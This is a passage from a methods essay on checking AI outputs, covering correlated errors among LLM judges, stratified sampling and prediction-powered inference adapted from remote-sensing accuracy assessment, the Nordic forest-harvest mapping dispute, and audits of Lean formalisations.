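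Even that figure may overstate how well the program did, because it also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the unaltered answers. The comparison is rough, since those answers had been picked to have errors planted in them, but the program seems to have withheld real errors only slightly more often than correct work.

Part of the reason may be that invented errors are tidier than real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared faulty programs written by students with faulty programs written by a language model. Annotators thought 83.7% of the model's programs were human work, and they rated the model's programs as more plausible than the students'. Yet 28.3% of the students' programs did not fit any single named type of error, often because they contained several mistakes or the whole approach was wrong. Planted errors that look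 realistic to a reviewer may still differ from the errors that occur in practice.

A team that has never thought about leap years will not plant a leap-year bug. Mistakes that earlier reviews missed and that were discovered later, for instance through a customer's complaint, are therefore better test material than invented ones. The number of errors also matters, because a rater who catches 60 out of 60 planted errors could still be missing nearly 5% of errors of that kind, at the usual 95% confidence level.

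### Why agreement is not evidence of accuracy

Two raters who each give the wrong verdict on 30% of yes-or-no items will agree on 58% of the items if their errors are independent (0.7² + 0.3²), and on all of them if they err on exactly the same items. The raters are equally accurate in both cases, but a project that selects raters for high agreement would choose the pair with identical errors, where the second rater's verdicts add no information.

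Poor labels can also make models look better than people. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examines ratings of classroom teaching, a task on which even experts are unreliable. One family of models seemed "super-human" by standard measures. Methods that accounted for unreliable labels exposed spurious correlations and racial biases in both models and people.

Statistical models can estimate accuracy from agreement, but only by assuming something about how errors coincide. Where the truth is known, an evaluator can count instead. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the error rates of two sources, and *p*₁₂ the share of items that both get wrong. The correlation between their errors is

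ρ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The error correlation, ρ, is zero when the reference and the classifier are wrong on the same items as often as they would be by chance. In Foody's simulation, where the reference was wrong on 10% of items and the classifier on 20%, ρ was 0.67 when the classifier repeated all the reference's errors. It could not go higher because the two error rates differ.

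The score becomes too high once the classifier repeats more than half of the reference's errors, which happens at ρ = 0.25 in this example. Since a fairly weak correlation can inflate the score, evaluators should report both ρ and the share of reference errors that the system repeats.

Evaluators should also calculate ρ separately for correct and flawed outputs. Suppose 10% of outputs are flawed, and two raters each miss half of the flawed ones, independently, and raise no false alarms. Then ρ is 0.47 across all outputs but zero among the flawed ones. The overall correlation arises only because both raters err more often on flawed outputs than on correct ones.

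This count needs many verified items. If the reference is 95% correct, 200 verified items will contain about ten reference errors. If the system repeats five of those, the 95% confidence interval for the share it repeats runs from 19% to 81%, which is too wide to tell whether the score is too high or too low.

### How often language models err together

Kim and colleagues made such counts using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 résumé-job pairings. The 60% agreement on wrong answers mentioned earlier comes from Helm. When two models both answered a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched 12.7% of the time, since most of the questions had ten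 options.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm. In the researchers' regression, two models from different companies pick the same wrong answer on Helm about 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Wrong answer keys may explain part of this. When the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer and be counted as sharing a mistake, which would make the best models look more alike than they are. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, for people as well as models, but one that fools both the system and the judge still inflates the score.

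When the researchers tested models as judges, the judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. Each judge on Helm was the most accurate model from its company. The researchers recommend using known answers to calibrate the error rates for each pairing of judge and model, since validating the judge once is not enough.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Many evaluators use a panel of AI judges and take a majority vote. How much the extra judges add depends on ρ. With independent errors, averaging *n* judgments divides the variance of the noise by *n*. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times larger than that. The panel is then worth only as much as a smaller number of independent judges:

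effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 votes and a hundred judges 1.98. The number never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer was treated as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

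The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Simulated judges with similar error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They agreed unanimously on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence. An evaluator who checks only the items on which judges disagree would miss all of these unanimous errors.

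The obvious remedies did little. Models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.389, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same company, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy gained 0.2 points.

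Kohli chose a third of the sentence pairs from those on which people disagreed most, so many pairs may have no clear right answer, and a model that disagrees with the human majority isn't necessarily wrong. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance, the panel was worth 1.99 votes. It scored 92.7% there, compared with 95.5% for its best member, though an evaluator needs known answers to tell which member is best.

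These models are no longer the newest. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, which suggests that newer models have more in common, although they may have less.

A low correlation does not guarantee that a panel will improve accuracy either. The formula gives only the reduction in scatter, and the earlier reviewers who usually missed a flaw did worse by majority vote than individually, even though their errors were independent.

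### Why asking again may not help

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that under a persistent shared bias, asking more judges to check a doubtful label, as evaluators often do, can fail no matter how many are asked.

In their model, each new judge either supports the current label or opposes it. Let *w* be the strength of the judge's skill, and *d* the strength with which a bias pulls the judge toward that label. The log-odds of support (the logarithm of the chance of support divided by the chance of opposition) are then

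- *w* if the label is correct and no bias is at work,
- −*w* if the label is wrong and no bias is at work,
- −*w* + *d* if the label is wrong and the bias favors it.

With *w* = 1, judges support a correct label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. If a bias of strength *d* = 2 favors the wrong label, the log-odds that a judge supports it are −1 + 2 = 1, so judges also support it 73% of the time. Whenever *d* = 2*w*, a correct label and a wrong one that the bias favors produce the same pattern of verdicts, and no number of further inspections can distinguish them.

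A method that assumes independent errors leaves out the bias. With *w* = 1, it multiplies the odds that the label is correct by about 2.72 for every supporting verdict and divides them by the same number for every opposing one. Starting from even odds, seven supporting verdicts out of ten raise the estimated probability that the label is correct to 98%. After a hundred verdicts at the same ratio, the estimate is nearly 100%, even though the label is wrong. The researchers prove that the estimate for a wrong label approaches 100% as verdicts accumulate whenever *d* is greater than *w*, meaning that the wrong label receives more than half of the verdicts.

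Using a method that allows for the bias still leaves the result uncertain. Suppose the method starts with a 50% chance that the label is correct and a 20% chance that the bias is at work. When *d* = 2*w* and the bias is supporting a wrong label, the probability it assigns to that label settles at 80%. That figure comes entirely from the starting assumptions, because the verdicts cannot separate the two explanations that remain.

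An exact match between *d* and 2*w* would be a coincidence. If they differ, the support rates differ too, and enough inspections will show which explanation is right, though more are needed when the rates are close. They can be very close in practice. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test of AI judges, follow-up judgments supported correct initial choices 68.8% of the time and incorrect ones 68.5% of the time. This method also requires knowing *w* and *d*, as the proofs assume, and estimating them takes items with known answers.

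Relabeling an item can help where inspecting it again cannot, provided that the bias affects the two tasks differently relative to the skill each requires. In one trial, judges checked the claim that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The initial verdict correctly called the claim false. But the researchers had supplied a background note with the wrong date, 22 September, and both the inspecting model and the relabeling model followed it. A third model, which never saw the note and looked up the evidence itself, restored the correct verdict.

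JABER, the researchers' quality control method based on this theory, decides after each verdict whether to accept the label, inspect it again, get a new label, send it for arbitration or give up. Its measured gains are modest. In simulations with known parameters, it lowered the combined cost of checks and penalties for wrong and unresolved labels by 4.65% on average compared with a version that tracks the label's correctness and the bias separately, and by 10.05% compared with one that plans only one check ahead.

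After calibration on 16 factual claims, JABER made no errors on 40 others. Those two alternatives also made none, but JABER's costs were 2.67% and 16.99% lower than theirs. The version that assumed independence made one error. With lower penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER cost 19.33% more than the version that tracks the two separately. The theorem about repeated inspection is more useful to most evaluators than the method.

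### What carries over from remote sensing

Written records of the labeling process and blind answer keys work for AI outputs with little change, although the record should also include the model version, the prompt and whatever the evaluator can find out about the model's training. Direct ratings also need planted errors, because a rater who sees the AI's output can approve it by trusting it too readily. A map interpreter who works blind avoids this problem because they never see the map's label.

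Mapmakers also have two interpreters independently label some of the same places, and use the disagreements to improve training and consistency. This works just as well with AI raters, as long as nobody treats the agreement rate as an accuracy rate.

One remote sensing rule is hard to apply to AI judges. Stehman and Foody accept reference labels made from the same images as the map if the procedure is different. For example, an algorithm might classify millions of places, while a person studies a few of them closely. The correlations in Kohli's experiment suggest that giving an AI judge a new prompt does not make the procedure different in this way.

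Stehman and Foody also want assessors to publish the sample locations so that others can check the labels. But publishing test questions with their answers could put them in the next model's training data. An evaluator can instead give them to an outside auditor, who can check a sample of the labels, including some that every judge agreed on.

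## Sampling outputs by strata so that costly checks go where they count

A reliable check of one AI output can take an expert hours, so an evaluator with thousands of outputs may be able to afford only a few hundred checks. Assessors of land cover maps face the same limit, and many of them deal with it by *stratified sampling*. A *stratum* is a group into which the evaluator sorts items before sampling, in order to sample each group at its own rate. The procedure has four steps:

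1. Sort all the outputs into strata by something already known about every one of them, such as the reviewer's verdict.
2. Draw outputs at random within each stratum.
3. Check the drawn outputs.
4. Weight each stratum's result by that stratum's share of all the outputs.

Leaving out the last step can ruin the result. Stehman and Foody show this with a map of four classes, A to D, on which assessors checked 25 places per class:

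| | Reference: A | Reference: B | Reference: C | Reference: D | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map: A | 21 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Map: B | 4 | 18 | 0 | 3 | 25% |
| Map: C | 0 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 10% |
| Map: D | 5 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 5% |

In the raw counts, the map correctly labels 21 of the 30 places that are really A (70% recall) and 16 of the 22 that are really D (73%). But the 25 places mapped as A represent 60% of the land, so each counts for 2.4% of the area. Each place mapped as B counts for 1%, each mapped as C for 0.4%, and each mapped as D for 0.2%.

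With these weights, class A really covers 21 × 2.4 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 55.4% of the area. The map correctly labels 50.4 of those 55.4 percentage points, a recall of 91%. Class D covers 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.4 + 16 × 0.2 = 7.4%, and the map correctly labels 3.2 percentage points of that, a recall of 43%. Most of the class D area that the map misses comes from the three places mapped as B, since each represents five times as much land as a place mapped as D. Precision doesn't change, because each class's precision is calculated within a single stratum.

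An evaluator can oversample any class as much as they like if the weights correct for it. Stehman and Foody call it a myth that the classes must be as common in the sample as in the population.

### Ten thousand outputs and four hundred checks

Suppose human reviewers have approved 9,000 of 10,000 outputs and rejected 1,000. The evaluator draws 200 from each group and checks them:

| Stratum | Outputs | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated number wrong |
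|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9,000 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 450 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 |

An estimated 1,250 outputs are wrong, so the true accuracy is about 87.5%, compared with 90% based on the reviewers' approvals. Without the weights, the estimate would be 57.5%, because 230 of the 400 sampled outputs are correct.

The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to the luck of the draw, follows from the strata. Let *W* be a stratum's share of all outputs, *p* the share of its checked outputs that are wrong, and *n* the number of checks. Then

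standard error = √(sum over strata of *W*² *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which here is √(0.9² × 0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.1² × 0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.014, or 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 84.7% to 90.3%. It just includes the reviewers' 90%, so these checks suggest that the approvals overstate accuracy without settling the matter.

The reviewers approved 450 of the 1,250 wrong outputs, a false approval rate of 36%. The raw counts, 10 out of 170, would give a rate of 6%.

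An evaluator who checked only the rejected outputs would miss those 450 wrong approvals. They would find that a fifth of the rejections were mistaken, add 200 outputs to the approved total and raise the score from 90% to 92%, moving it further from the true value. The second review of the French land cover map had the same fault.

### How to divide the checks

An equal split is a poor choice if the evaluator wants only the overall accuracy. The standard error is smallest when the number of checks in each stratum is proportional to *W*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which favors strata that are large or mixed. In the example, that puts 332 of the 400 checks on outputs the reviewers approved and only 68 on those they rejected. The standard error falls to 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 for an equal split and 1.7 for a plain random sample of 400.

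The best split depends on the question and on *p*, which the evaluator has to guess or estimate from a small pilot. Stehman and Foody recommend equal numbers when assessors want similar precision for every class, and they warn that a split that is good for one estimate can be bad for another. An evaluator who wants to know how often reviewers reject correct work needs plenty of checks among the rejections.

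Precision depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share of outputs they cover. Two hundred checks give about as precise an estimate for 9 million approved outputs as for 9,000.

Evaluators often check outputs in batches to save setup time. Setting up a software project to test one output may take a day, and testing another 19 from the same project may take only an hour more. But outputs from the same project tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation in correctness within a project is 0.2, checking 20 outputs from each of ten projects gives as much information as 200/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 42, independent checks. Stehman and Foody warn that formulas that ignore such clusters can seriously understate the uncertainty.

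### What to sort by

In a good stratum, nearly all the outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. Poorly chosen strata make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, even if the strata come from the labels under test. Stehman and Foody make this point about strata based on a map's own classes. An evaluator can therefore stratify outputs by an AI judge's confidence without trusting the judge. If the judge is often confidently wrong, enough random checks in the high-confidence stratum will show it.

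Disagreement among judges is useful in the same way, since contested outputs probably contain more errors and should be sampled at a higher rate. Outputs with unanimous verdicts still need some checks, because such verdicts were sometimes wrong in Kohli's panel.

Sometimes the strata should follow the question under study. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examines what happens when language models label online comments and researchers use the labels to study how conversations turn hostile. The models' errors made it seem that addressing someone as "you" led to escalation. Whether errors distort a finding depends on where in the conversation they fall, which overall agreement with human labels does not show. The paper recommends validating the model on a sample stratified by the structure under study, here presumably comments that follow a "you" and comments that don't. The model can help decide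 which comments people label, but the reported result should come from the human labels. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluation that compares task types should stratify by task type.

Strata can also reflect how hard an output is to check. Stehman and Foody mention map assessors who group places by the cost of reaching them and sample the cheaper ones more heavily. The standard rule divides the sampling rate by the square root of the cost, so outputs that cost four times as much to check are sampled at half the rate, other things being equal. The rate must not fall to zero in any stratum. If nobody can check 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs, the overall accuracy could lie anywhere in a ten-point range, however many of the others the evaluator checks. Scalable oversight is meant for such outputs, so an evaluation of it should report how many there are.

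Each checked output keeps its weight in later analyses, whatever the strata. In the example, each checked approval represents 45 outputs and each checked rejection represents five. An evaluator who later tests a new AI judge on the same outputs can reuse the checks, but only with these weights, even if the new judge would have sorted the outputs differently.

### Errors too rare for the sample

Suppose the reviewers are very good, and only 0.5% of the 9,000 approved outputs are wrong. That is 45 outputs, and some of them may be dangerous. Two hundred random checks have a 37% chance of missing all of them (0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.37). A 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 600 checks.

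The standard error formula also fails for a stratum with no detected errors, because *p* = 0 makes that stratum's contribution zero. The evaluator would then report an error rate of zero with no uncertainty. If 200 checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1.5%, which still allows for about 134 wrong outputs.

Finer strata, like planted errors, help only if the evaluator already suspects where the errors are. If all 45 wrong outputs were among 500 that handle dates, 50 checks in that group would miss them all less than 1% of the time. Strata based on reviewers' verdicts and an AI judge's confidence can make matters worse, because errors that both the reviewers and the judge miss end up in the stratum that looks safest, which usually has the lowest sampling rate.

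### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluators of AI systems often have a cheap label for every output, usually from an AI judge, and a trusted label for a few. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a statistical method that dates from 2023, combines the two:

estimate = average cheap label over all outputs − average of (cheap label − trusted label) over the checked outputs

If the evaluator uses the reviewers' verdicts on the same 10,000 outputs as the cheap labels and draws 400 outputs at random without strata, a typical sample would contain 18 wrong approvals and eight wrong rejections. The rate from the cheap labels is then too high by (18 − 8)/400, or 2.5 points, so the estimate is 90% − 2.5% = 87.5%. The standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 1.7 for the 400 checks alone, because the gap between the two labels varies less from output to output than the trusted label does.

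*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any number of AI-judge labels and trusted labels. The estimate doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or false approval rate, unlike the error-rate corrections covered in a later section. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which applies PPI to search rankings, notes that each additional AI-judged example reduces the variance without adding bias. But once there are many AI-judge labels, adding more helps little, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the few hundred trusted labels.

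A refined version gives the cheap labels a weight, λ, that depends on how informative they are:

estimate = accuracy in the checked sample + λ × (approval rate among all outputs − approval rate in the checked sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the cheap labels.

Remote sensing has had a closely related method, the *post-stratified estimator*, since at least 1982. Assessors draw a simple random sample, then sort it by map class and weight each class by its known share of the map. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024) prove in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* that the two methods give nearly the same area estimates and confidence intervals when the map is large.

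In the example, approved outputs are right 95% of the time and rejected ones 20% of the time, a difference of 75 points. Suppose that by chance approved outputs make up 92% of the checked sample instead of the true 90%. The sample's accuracy is then too high by 0.02 × 75 = 1.5 points. Post-stratification removes this error by restoring the shares to 90% and 10%. PPI removes it by setting λ to 0.75, the best value for yes-or-no labels. If the evaluator estimates λ as the difference between the two accuracy rates in the sample, the two formulas are identical. Both methods have a standard error of 1.2 points in this example.

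Lu and colleagues tested the methods on deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon, using 1,386 reference points and a map of 4.4 billion pixels. PPI improved precision as much as having 1.8 times as many reference points would, and post-stratification as much as having 1.9 times as many. Sampling by strata from the start was equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many, with or without PPI. The strata came from a separate map that distinguished stable forest from land that had been cleared, disturbed or regrown.

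A simulation of maize fields in Iowa, where maize covered 35% of the area, used a map degraded to miss 40% of the maize without labeling any other land as maize. The map was still 86% accurate, but counting its pixels put maize at only 21% of the area. PPI corrected this underestimate with 100 reference points, whose labels were assumed to be correct.

PPI can also handle graded scores and relationships between variables, which the post-stratified estimator cannot. Whether it is worth the trouble depends on how well the cheap labels predict the trusted ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula

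effective number of checks = *n* / (1 − *R*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

where *n* is the number of checked outputs, *N* the number of all outputs, and *R* the correlation between cheap and trusted labels. In the running example *R*² is 0.46, so 400 checks do the work of about 720. Arawjo advises aiming for an *R*² of at least 0.4 and ignoring the judge below 0.2. There should be at least 30 trusted labels for each system or condition, and never fewer than 15.

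Arawjo also shows what can happen without the correction. Trained raters scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics. Six AI judges scored the same essays, and their average agreed with the raters well enough to count as "substantial agreement" by a common standard. But the judges scored one topic too generously and another slightly too harshly, so a standard test on their scores found a highly significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002). With PPI and 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of the essays for people to score, the corrected test raised a false alarm 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

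The checked outputs must not be used to improve the judge. If a developer reads the disagreements and adjusts the judge's prompt, the judge will do better on those outputs than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

### When people choose what to check

All of these methods require outputs to be drawn at random with known probabilities. Reviewers tend to look at what seems suspicious, and users report outputs that annoyed them. Putting labels collected this way into the PPI formula can produce badly wrong estimates. For example, suppose the cheap label marks 90% of all outputs "right", and reviewers check only the ones it marks "wrong". If the trusted label marks a fifth of those "right", the formula adds 20% to the original 90% and estimates that 110% of outputs are right.

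Milder imbalances produce numbers that are wrong but believable. The 200 approved and 200 rejected outputs in the stratified sample contain ten wrong approvals and 40 wrong rejections. Without the weights, the formula gives 90% + 7.5% = 97.5%, ten points above the weighted estimate.

Arawjo's simulations include evaluations in which people label mainly suspicious or borderline items. Most PPI tests that compared systems on the same items averaged a false alarm rate near the intended 5%, probably because the selection distorts both sides of the comparison similarly. Tests that compared separate groups of items raised too many false alarms, especially when the selection was strong. Arawjo calls random selection "not optional", but still considers PPI worthwhile overall when random selection is impossible, as long as researchers disclose the problem.

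Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, works out when the intervals are valid if some places are more likely than others to get a reference label. If the chances are known, dividing each correction by its place's chance of selection gives an unbiased estimate, even if neighboring places have similar errors. If they are unknown, researchers can try to adjust for other variables, such as location, but any imbalance those variables miss can shift the estimate by a fixed amount. The standard error doesn't include this shift because it measures only how much the estimate would vary between samples. The interval can therefore miss the truth far too often even when the standard error is accurate. Adding labels may then make the interval miss more often, because it narrows around the wrong value.

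Shirota proves that the shift becomes negligible under certain conditions on the errors and on how well the adjustment fits, but these conditions are hard to verify for real maps and would be at least as hard to verify for user complaints. Shirota analyzes relationships between variables and warns that an adjustment that works for an average may fail for a relationship.

Some records lack one kind of label entirely. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) deals with selective human review that leaves negative labels "structurally missing", as might happen if people only confirm good outputs. Reweighting can't fix this, because there are no negative labels to reweight. The paper uses a method designed for positive and unlabeled examples, and this brought an AI judge's decisions closer to human preferences.

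Evaluators can still focus on suspicious outputs if they select outputs at random and give the suspicious ones a higher chance. A system might send an expert every flagged output and a random 2% of the rest, and record each output's chance of selection. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the audits as results come in and produces intervals that stay valid whenever the evaluator stops. In one simulation, where all the AI judges failed together on about 8% of the items, the intervals remained valid and the method needed fewer human labels than competing methods. The intervals are valid because the audits are random, and the judges' quality affects only how many labels the method needs.

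Checkers can also spoil a random sample after it is drawn by quietly replacing outputs that prove difficult. Stehman and Foody suggest registering the sample before anyone collects the labels. AI evaluators can do this easily because their outputs are already in a database, unlike field sites, which clouds or swamps can make inaccessible.

### If the check is wrong

Stratification determines which outputs the evaluator checks, and its statistics are calculated on the assumption that those checks are correct. Stehman and Foody state this assumption for maps. PPI has the same limit, because it estimates the average *trusted* label, including any errors in those labels. In the simulation where all the AI judges failed together, the human labels still served as the truth.

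Suppose that in the running example 10% of the approved outputs are wrong, and the checkers, who have the same blind spot as the reviewers, notice only half of these errors. They still find ten errors in 200 checks. The estimate is still 87.5% with a standard error of 1.4 points, but the true accuracy is 83%, outside the confidence interval. Checking all 10,000 outputs this way would reduce the standard error to zero and leave the estimate at 87.5%.

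Checkers can also wrongly fail correct outputs. Each approved output they check represents 45 outputs, so wrongly failing two adds 90 false errors to the estimated total. Rechecking only the failures would remove these false errors but leave the missed ones in place, so a second checker should also review a random share of the passes. The second check helps only if it uses information or a process that the first one lacked, such as running the invoice program on a leap year's data.

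## Obtaining verification that does not share the blind spot

*Independent verification* is a check that uses different information or a different process from those that produced the reference label. Judges miss errors because they lack attention, skill or information, and a second check has to supply whichever was missing. A slower reading can catch what a hurried reviewer skipped, and a specialist can recognize what a novice would not, but neither helps if the material both reviewers read doesn't contain the answer.

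A sharper satellite image still can't show what lies under the trees, but someone in the forest can count the stumps and ask the owner when the felling took place.

### Forest harvests in Finland and Sweden

In 2020 Guido Ceccherini and colleagues reported in *Nature* that forest harvesting in several EU countries had risen abruptly after 2015, by 54% in Finland and 36% in Sweden. They counted pixels marked as forest loss in Global Forest Change, a world map made from Landsat satellite images.

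Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues (2022), in *Harvested area did not increase abruptly*, compared the map with more than 120,000 observations from 44,000 forest plots in the two countries. Field crews remeasure the trees in these plots every five years and record any felling. They found that the map abruptly became better at detecting harvests after 2015. If a map finds 60% of the harvested area in one period and 80% in the next, it will show a 33% increase even when loggers cut the same area in both.

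Much of the apparent increase came from thinning, in which loggers remove only some of the trees. The map had missed a lot of this thinning before 2015. Thinning accounts for two-thirds of the harvested area in Finland and Sweden, according to an earlier critique, *Concerns about reported harvested area in European forests*.

Breidenbach and colleagues calculated that the reported increases were too high by 188% for Finland and 851% for Sweden. That implies increases of about 19% and 4%, although they say a proper estimate of the harvested area would take further work. According to Natural Resources Institute Finland's *Contrary to claims in Nature harvested area did not increase abruptly*, official statistics, which usually come from the companies that buy the timber, show a moderate increase in Finland and no change in Sweden. Two of the critics work at that institute, but the timber records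 depend on neither the satellites nor the field plots.

### Can the same images check the map?

Stehman and Foody accept checking a map against the same images it was made from, if the check uses a different procedure, but they have in mind cases where no better images exist. Their example is a study of land cover change, which may have to use Landsat for both the map and the check. The forest dispute is a good test of their view.

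After the first criticisms, Ceccherini's team had people classify more than 5,000 places by eye. They used aerial photographs to determine whether the forest had been cut, and Landsat data only to determine the year. The new estimate for the two countries combined was still a 35% increase. Breidenbach and colleagues objected that Landsat had become more sensitive over time, so some harvests from the earlier period would have been dated to the later one.

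In *Potentials and limitations of NFIs and remote sensing*, Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues (2022) replied, in effect, with Stehman and Foody's argument. They wrote that the map's algorithm had changed, but that the newest satellite had been in service since 2013 and the people dating the harvests hadn't used the algorithm. Breidenbach and colleagues wrote in a rejoinder that the team had dated the harvests from a processed mosaic of Landsat images, in which clouds can shift the apparent year. The map's producers had also warned that the newest satellite might detect more disturbance.

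The field data had a similar weakness. Crews who return every five years can only estimate when a harvest happened, so Breidenbach and colleagues used the map's year wherever the map and the crew had both recorded a loss. Ceccherini and colleagues called this circular, and noted that the two sources had originally given the same year for only 35% of such plots in Finland and 20% in Sweden. Breidenbach and colleagues replied that using the map's dates could only have made the map look better.

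Neither side counted how many of the 5,000 places had the wrong year. But the timber records fit the field data much better than they fit a 35% increase, so the second look probably inherited an error from Landsat. The photographs were independent evidence of whether a forest had been cut, but the dispute was about when it had been cut.

Stehman and Foody's rule therefore works for errors of attention and skill. A careful person can correct an algorithm's misreading of something visible in the image, but a new procedure won't find an answer that the image doesn't contain. Similarly, a second reader of the invoice program could spot the missing leap day because the mistake is in the code. But if the program filed each invoice under the month of issue and the company's accountants used the month of payment, reading the code wouldn't reveal the mismatch, and an evaluator would have to ask the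 accountants.

### Proofs that a machine checks

A formal proof is the strictest check available for an AI output. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Confident prose doesn't affect the result, and the checker is as reliable at the end of a long proof as at the start. But it only tests whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to make sure that this statement is the theorem people had in mind.

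Verification that does not share the blind spot is hard to obtain. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main results of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand, leaving the proofs for others to supply. The team, which included mathematicians with Lean experience, reviewed each translation in depth, then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, look for mistakes. This audit found errors in 11 of the 50 translations. In another seven cases, the published theorem was false as written, mostly because it left out a trivial assumption.

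So at least 22% of the statements contained a mistake that expert review had missed. The true figure may be higher, because the AI auditors worked from the same papers and Lean files as the reviewers and could have overlooked some of the same mistakes. By 2 October 2026, AI systems entered on a public leaderboard had produced accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 corrected statements, but there was no common rule on how much people could help.

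*EconCSLib* (2026), a project that formalizes research in economics and computation, also found that most of its problems arose in matching the Lean statement to the paper. One subtle error is to list the result among the assumptions, which makes the proof valid but doesn't establish the result. To help reviewers compare the two versions, the project has a language model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematical notation without seeing the paper. As in blind labeling, withholding the paper keeps it from influencing the translation.

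*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that a proof accepted by Lean does not guarantee that the accompanying proof in ordinary language is correct. It also warns that one wrongly translated statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, could undermine everything built on it. This risk is serious for definitions but smaller for a lemma with a misleading name, because Lean has still checked what the lemma states. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on the final theorem and the definitions it uses. This greatly reduces the work of reviewing a proof like Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines but whose conclusion concerns only whole numbers and their powers.

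### Tests, measurements, outcomes and better-informed experts

Most AI outputs are not theorems, and the checks available for them give weaker guarantees.

*Running the output* shows what it does, whatever a reader believes about it. The mathematical equivalent is to try a theorem on particular cases, which Browning and colleagues encouraged their AI auditors to do. In one published theorem, the upper limit on a probability is proportional to the logarithm of a quantity ℓ. When ℓ is 1, the limit is zero but the probability is not, so the theorem fails. Its published statement omitted the condition that ℓ must be at least 2.

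Tests cover only the cases somebody tries. If a tester runs the invoice program on 500 invoices with random dates from a four-year period, there is a 71% chance that none of them is dated 29 February. A test also needs an expected result. If the model that wrote the program also supplies the expected totals, the program and the totals may both leave out the leap day.

*Physical measurement* can overturn an assumption that a whole field shares. *Mekong delta much lower than previously assumed in sea-level rise impact assessments* (Minderhoud, Coumou and colleagues, 2019) put the delta's average height at about 0.8 meters above sea level, when earlier work had assumed about 2.6. In 2026 Seeger and Minderhoud examined 385 studies of coastal hazards around the world. According to the University of Cologne, more than 90% of them relied on models that estimate sea level from the Earth's gravity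 and rotation instead of using measured sea levels. Measured levels were on average 0.24 to 0.27 meters higher than two widely used models implied, according to Spatial Source's *Global sea-level rise inaccurately assessed*. A one-meter rise would put 31% to 37% more land below the sea when calculated from measured levels than from modeled ones.

Hundreds of studies could agree here because they shared a starting point. The case also shows how an accurate measurement can mislead, as when a surveyor records the height of the land correctly relative to the wrong zero level and so misjudges the flood risk. Similarly, a laboratory test of an AI-designed drug may accurately measure an effect on cells that does not carry over to patients.

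*Later outcomes* can expose errors that nobody thought to look for. In October 2026, the public repository FormalConjectures held 3,604 Lean statements and had received 511 corrections to statements that did not match their intended meaning. Some statements may have needed more than one correction, so fewer than 511 may have been faulty. But outcomes arrive late, and errors in statements that nobody uses may never be found. Browning and colleagues report no further mistakes in their 50 statements since release, although those had been public for less than seven weeks.

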